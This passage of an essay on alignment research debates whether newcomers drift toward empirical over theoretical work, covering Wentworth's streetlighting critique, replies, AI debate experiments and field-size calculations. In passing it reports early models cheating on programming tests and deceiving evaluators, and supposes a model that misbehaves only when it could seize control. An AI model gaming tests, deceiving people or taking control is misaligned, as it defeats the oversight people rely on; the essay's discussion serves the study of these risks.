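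Access to models helps explain when empirical work took off. All ten interpretability groups in the September 2025 count date from 2021 or later, when language models were available to study. Computing power now seems to be a minor obstacle, at least for people inside a good programme. MATS had set aside up to $12,000 for each fellow, and Kidd said most spent far less. For early 2027, MATS offers up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks. A student at home can't spend that much, but an exercise on GPT-2 doesn't require it.

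Many people also believe that experiments teach more. Kidd thinks the field's central ideas are still its most promising, and would advise a strong iterator not to drop them to look for a new paradigm. The interviewer mentioned a survey by AE Studio, an organisation that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, in which most researchers thought the field didn't yet have all the ideas it needed. Kidd doubted that the respondents were typical. Someone who agrees that new ideas are needed can still expect to find them by running experiments.

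Exercises might produce a belief like this. A student who spends a month getting quick, clear answers from a language model may come to feel that research should work that way. This is plausible and close to what Popper feared, but nobody has measured it.

### How to find out

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, that people stay with whatever they practised. ARENA's surveys don't show whether anyone changed direction. ARENA could ask participants to divide 100 points among research areas by interest at the start, at the end and six months later, and ask rejected applicants the same question. If the two groups began with similar interests and only the participants moved towards interpretability, the course would be a likely cause.

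MATS already has some of the data it would need to test this. It can match people who apply more than once, so it could check whether those who attended ARENA between two applications ticked different tracks the second time. But a fault in the summer 2026 form showed many applicants the wrong follow-up questions, so the record of which courses they had taken is unreliable for most of them.

Giving newcomers a choice between equally good exercises would also help to separate the explanations. The Iliad Intensive offers a choice between proofs and code on its reinforcement learning day. If people mainly follow the exercises available, a mixed group of newcomers should divide fairly evenly. If they are thinking about jobs or believe that experiments teach more, most should still choose the code. Iliad's own students wouldn't be a fair sample because it selects them for mathematics, but another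 course could offer the same choice.

An experiment would be better still. Organisers could give half of a large group of newcomers good theory exercises and the other half equally good coding exercises, then record which tracks they later applied for. Suppose 31% of the coding group ticked theory, the same share as among MATS's applicants. If the theory exercises raised that share to 41%, the organisers would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than any course admits, but MATS turned away over 2,000 applicants for summer 2026 and could invite them to take part.

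MATS applications may already provide a rougher test. Applications for the summer 2026 programme closed in January, Lang and colleagues published the Iliad materials in May, and applications for winter 2027 closed on 6 September. If missing exercises had been holding people back, the share of applicants who ticked theory might have risen above 31% in the winter round. The comparison is complicated, though, because MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks for that cohort instead of five, and four months is a short time to work through a course of that size. The following year's applications would be a fairer test, unless employers have begun to hire more connectors by then, which could itself raise interest in theory.

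## Is the tilt towards empirical research a mistake?

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, who also wrote the *Framing Practicum* exercises, argued that the tilt is a mistake. He compares alignment researchers to the drunk in an old joke, who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. He argues that most researchers choose problems they can make progress on, and that few of those problems are likely to determine whether people survive superintelligent AI.

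### How a field could drift

Wentworth imagines two newcomers with computer science degrees and a few months of funding. Alice works on ELK, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she has made no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, has some small results to show, and continues. His funders can easily see that he is making progress, but it is much harder for them to see whether the work matters.

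A field can drift this way even if nobody prefers easy problems. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and only those with results after six months continue. If 10% of the first group and 80% of the second have results, 90 people remain, and 80 of them (89%) are working on the easy problem. After another six months at the same rates, 1 person is left on the hard problem and 64 on the easy one.

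The calculation gives the same result whether the easy problem is crucial or worthless. Wentworth accepts this and assumes that most current work misses the hard problems. Readers who doubt that assumption have to look for the argument in other essays.

Wentworth also thinks that individuals flinch from hard problems. Carol, a third newcomer, realises that if a thief can fool the camera, people may never learn that the diamond has gone, so they can't correct the system. She wonders whether any method could work without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and returns to an easier problem. She then justifies the switch, for example by calling the easier version a useful step. This may well happen, but it is hard to test, because Wentworth can treat any defence of her work as another rationalisation.

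### Recruiting physicists

Wentworth proposes recruiting people who can see how to start on the hard problems, since they will have less reason to avoid them. In Wentworth's experience physicists often can, and the work takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. Wentworth blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. Wentworth also wants the new recruits to form a mostly separate community, so that the rest of the field doesn't reward them for easier work.

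Wentworth has tried training people instead, and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. Wentworth's explanation in the comments is less discouraging for exercise writers than that conclusion sounds. Physicists know a lot of applied mathematics, so they notice when a new problem resembles one they have seen and borrow its tools, much as in Kuhn's account of Huygens and the pendulum. Wentworth thought self-study could in principle supply most of this knowledge if people stayed motivated, and that they could practise on interesting problems, preferably outside AI.

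Another commenter thought other skills were scarce, such as inventing concepts, noticing one's own confusion and tolerating it for years. Problem sets with solutions give little practice at these skills. A physics PhD student who wanted to help had no research ideas in alignment yet, and feared that applying to MATS would lead to the kind of work Wentworth was criticising. Physicists recruited to the field would still need somewhere to begin.

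### Learning from failure

One reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, because people should work on problems they have some chance of solving. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people at MATS.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, compared Wentworth's argument to an older one about language. Some researchers argued that neural networks learned only the surface of language, so making them bigger would not lead to real understanding. Many held this view well into the era of GPT models. Gao said that when GPT-2 appeared, it was unclear whether its stories about unicorns were a first step towards general intelligence or a passing amusement. He suggested that interpretability may be in a similar position now.

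The comparison shows how badly people can misjudge an experimental programme when they rely on a theory of what the solution must look like, but it doesn't show that alignment experiments will succeed. People who trained larger language models could measure how much better the models predicted text, but there is no comparable measure of progress towards controlling a superintelligent system.

Researchers have since relied more on the argument that they can fail and learn from it. The AI news site Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job believing that current strategies would be enough. Garriga-Alonso argues that models improve smoothly and that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage, so people can make many mistakes and learn from them. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, similarly argues that researchers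 can improve safeguards along with each model. Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger studies "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately misalign in a particular way. They can then test remedies on a known fault.

Researchers have also revised some expectations because of current models. In 2019, prominent AI researchers were debating whether anyone could get AI to understand human values. The leading systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulations, which contained little about human values. Language models have since learned a great deal about them from human writing. Researchers now face a different problem from the one they expected, which is that a model can understand what people want and still not do it.

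Experiments have found worrying behaviour too. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* discusses the fear that extensive reinforcement learning would make models deceptive. Early models trained this way did cheat on programming tests and deceive people in evaluations. Leike nevertheless thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable. Researchers studied these failures in models that weren't yet powerful enough to do much harm.

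Other defenders of empirical work point to theory's record. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, expected the vast majority of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover to be empirical, and was sceptical of most theoretical research. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that nearly all progress in deep learning came from experiments, intuition and crude fixes, so progress in alignment probably will too.

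That history leaves out some of what conceptual research contributed. Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, gives the example of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its situation. The idea made little sense in the standard terms of machine learning, such as agents and reward functions. Alignment researchers were using it before mainstream researchers took it seriously, and it turned out to describe language models well. Researchers who now test whether a model knows it is being evaluated depend on that earlier work, even though it produced no theorem.

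### When safety research makes AI more useful

Experiments can also have a downside that most theory avoids. In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how alignment researchers there helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size.

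Some of the same researchers worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because looking things up might make it more honest. WebGPT led directly to ChatGPT, whose success brought many billions of dollars into AI. Paul Christiano, who did much of the early work on human feedback, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good examples of dialogue instead of with human feedback. Ngo doubts this because of the results with the smaller model. If Ngo is right, some empirical safety research helped bring forward the systems it was meant to prepare for, leaving less time for every other approach.

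### Will results on today's models carry over?

Many empirical researchers agree with Wentworth that the hardest part is still ahead. Hubinger judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned, but he still holds the view in his title, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise finds that more capable models are better aligned, but that alignment isn't improving fast enough for the higher stakes. Leike told Transformer in early 2026 that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman. STOC's new rules for AI-generated papers show that parts of theoretical computer science have already become harder to oversee.

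The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from the easy cases. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose essay Wentworth cites for the premise about hard problems, expects a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't. Soares imagines someone scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. They learn to decode what the animals see, and their methods still work on primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scans no longer show what it is thinking about.

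A simple calculation shows what is at stake. If a model passes 1,000 tests in a row, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of no failures would be

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

But the calculation assumes that the model will face situations like those in the tests. If it misbehaves only when it could take control, and none of the tests gave it that chance, the 1,000 passes put no limit on how often it would misbehave if it had one.

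A reply to Hubinger on the Alignment Forum, also titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, argues that current models do provide evidence about the hard part. Developers have built intelligent systems that don't ruthlessly optimise for a goal, and the reply's author doubts that reinforcement learning selects strongly enough to turn them into systems that do. More tests of today's models can't settle the disagreement, but a sudden change like the one Soares expects would weaken this argument, and continued gradual change would strengthen it.

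They also disagree about time. Wentworth told Gao that if people had about ten times as long as they seemed to have, interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems. So Wentworth's complaint about interpretability is largely that it is too slow. A short deadline is at least as bad for agent foundations, where Altair had no testable theory after three years.

A short deadline can also push experimenters towards less ambitious goals. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a team that moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on tasks it can test on current models, chosen as stand-ins for important safety problems. The team should now find out sooner whether a method works, but it relies more heavily on the tasks resembling those problems.

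### From a theorem about debate to experiments

Adam Shai, whose team found belief states inside transformers, took a position between the two sides in his response to Wentworth's post. He disagrees with much of mainstream alignment research, but thinks that people who believe it is mistaken have to show this or do better. Turning an idea into an experiment helps convince others and helps theorists notice when they are fooling themselves. Debate, the research that Wentworth gave to Bob, is a good test of this view.

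Debate began with an analogy from complexity theory. A chess puzzle might ask whether White can force a win in two moves. If each turn has 30 legal moves, White's two moves and Black's reply give 30³, or 27,000, lines of play. A judge who can't check them all can let one debater choose White's moves and the other choose Black's, then look only at the final position. If both play perfectly, White's debater wins exactly when the answer is yes. The theorem about PSPACE that students prove at the Iliad Intensive generalises this idea.

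Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) contained that theorem and a small experiment. In the experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Given six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two search programs took turns choosing the pixels, one to support the correct digit and the other a wrong one, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%.

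Experiments with human debaters at OpenAI went less well, because some dishonest debaters used the obfuscated arguments that Iliad's students learn about. Theorists later designed the prover-estimator version of debate to handle such arguments. The experiments exposed a weak assumption in the theory, that both sides play perfectly, and the theory was precise enough for theorists to see where it needed repair.

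In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate with language models. Two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help. These judges didn't have the full text, which is different from being unable to understand it. When Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested tasks where the judge had all the text, debate had mixed benefits over asking the judge directly.

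Debate therefore passes Shai's test quite well, but the theory had less influence on the systems companies built. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that debate and similar proposals, whatever their theoretical merits, quickly became disconnected from the engineering. Their inventors mostly went on to train language models with human feedback, which a company interested only in capability would also have wanted to do. A theorist who wants to change practice has to ask whether anyone has used a method and whether it keeps the property the proof depends on.

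The test could also reject some valuable theory. In a discussion of *What just happened?*, one participant pointed out that expected utility theory changed how many people think about decisions. A theory of agency might do the same, and experiments would be a poor measure of its value. But while researchers are still developing such a theory, funders can rely on little besides the researchers' own judgement of whether it is going well.

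### Where to send the next researcher

Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on these facts. One theorist in the discussion of Wentworth's post considered current empirical work valuable but thought an additional person could do more good by working on theory, because so few people do.

Take the September 2025 count of 8 people in agent foundations and about 120 in interpretability. Suppose each field's output grows with the logarithm of its size, so that each new person adds less than the last. One more person then adds

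agent foundations: ln(9/8) ≈ 0.118

interpretability: ln(121/120) ≈ 0.0083

The first number is about 14 times the second, so someone should send the next person to agent foundations unless they think progress in interpretability is more than about 14 times as important. The formula is only an illustration. Returns might rise at first if a field needs a minimum number of people to check one another's work. A newcomer with good programming skills and little mathematics would also contribute more to interpretability, whatever the ratio.

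People also differ in which futures they want to prepare for. If AI remains correctable for a long time, most progress will probably come from experiments. If it doesn't, a theory that applies to much more capable systems would be extremely valuable, if someone finishes it in time. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise the conference that Wentworth praised, considers theory neglected and potentially crucial, but accepts that it may come too late or never work as hoped. A funder who thinks both futures are reasonably likely can support both kinds of research without deciding which side is right.

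### Fixing a framework too early

Better exercises might bring more people into theory but also do harm by making a mistaken framework standard. Ngo describes a similar problem with the alignment community's attempts to express its ideas in the language of machine learning. Ngo thinks people wasted time and sometimes confused themselves this way, and regrets having encouraged it.

One example is goal misgeneralisation, a term that appears in an exercise in Ngo's own introductory curriculum. A robot that has collected rubbish only in kitchens may learn to go to kitchens. Calling this misgeneralisation implies that there was a correct way to generalise from its training. But "collect rubbish" and "go to kitchens" fit the training equally well, and only the designers' intentions make one of them correct. In Ngo's view, the deeper problem is that correct generalisation isn't well defined. A participant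 could complete the curriculum's exercise, correctly distinguish the term from specification gaming, and become more confident in a confused concept.

Ngo doesn't think translating alignment ideas into machine learning terms always did harm. Machine learning researchers pushed alignment researchers to be more precise, and translating one idea, out-of-context reasoning, seems to have led to interesting experiments. The risk isn't limited to theory, either. Students who learn interpretability from ARENA's notebooks also absorb a view of which parts of a model are worth studying, and the field has many more of those exercises than theoretical ones.

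Exercises can also expose a bad framework. A teacher could ask students to describe two sets of designers who give a robot identical training but want different things from it. The students would find that the same behaviour is correct for one set and a failure for the other, which is Ngo's criticism. Similarly, someone who tries to find an agent that satisfies Li's axioms will discover that it can't prefer any outcome to any other, and a reader who tried Thornley's first policy found that it refuses a good trade. A vague framework is harder to test this way, because nobody can derive anything clearly wrong from it.

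This works best for contradictions and absurd results. A framework can be consistent and give sensible answers to every assigned problem, yet still leave out whatever will matter most in a real system. Kuhn's physicists could rely on measurements to reveal such omissions eventually. Teachers of alignment theory could instead set the same question in two rival formalisms and ask students to find a case where the two give different answers. For instance, students could compare an agent that assigns a 5% probability to a meteor strike with one that plans for the worst case, and say which they would trust to run a power station and why.
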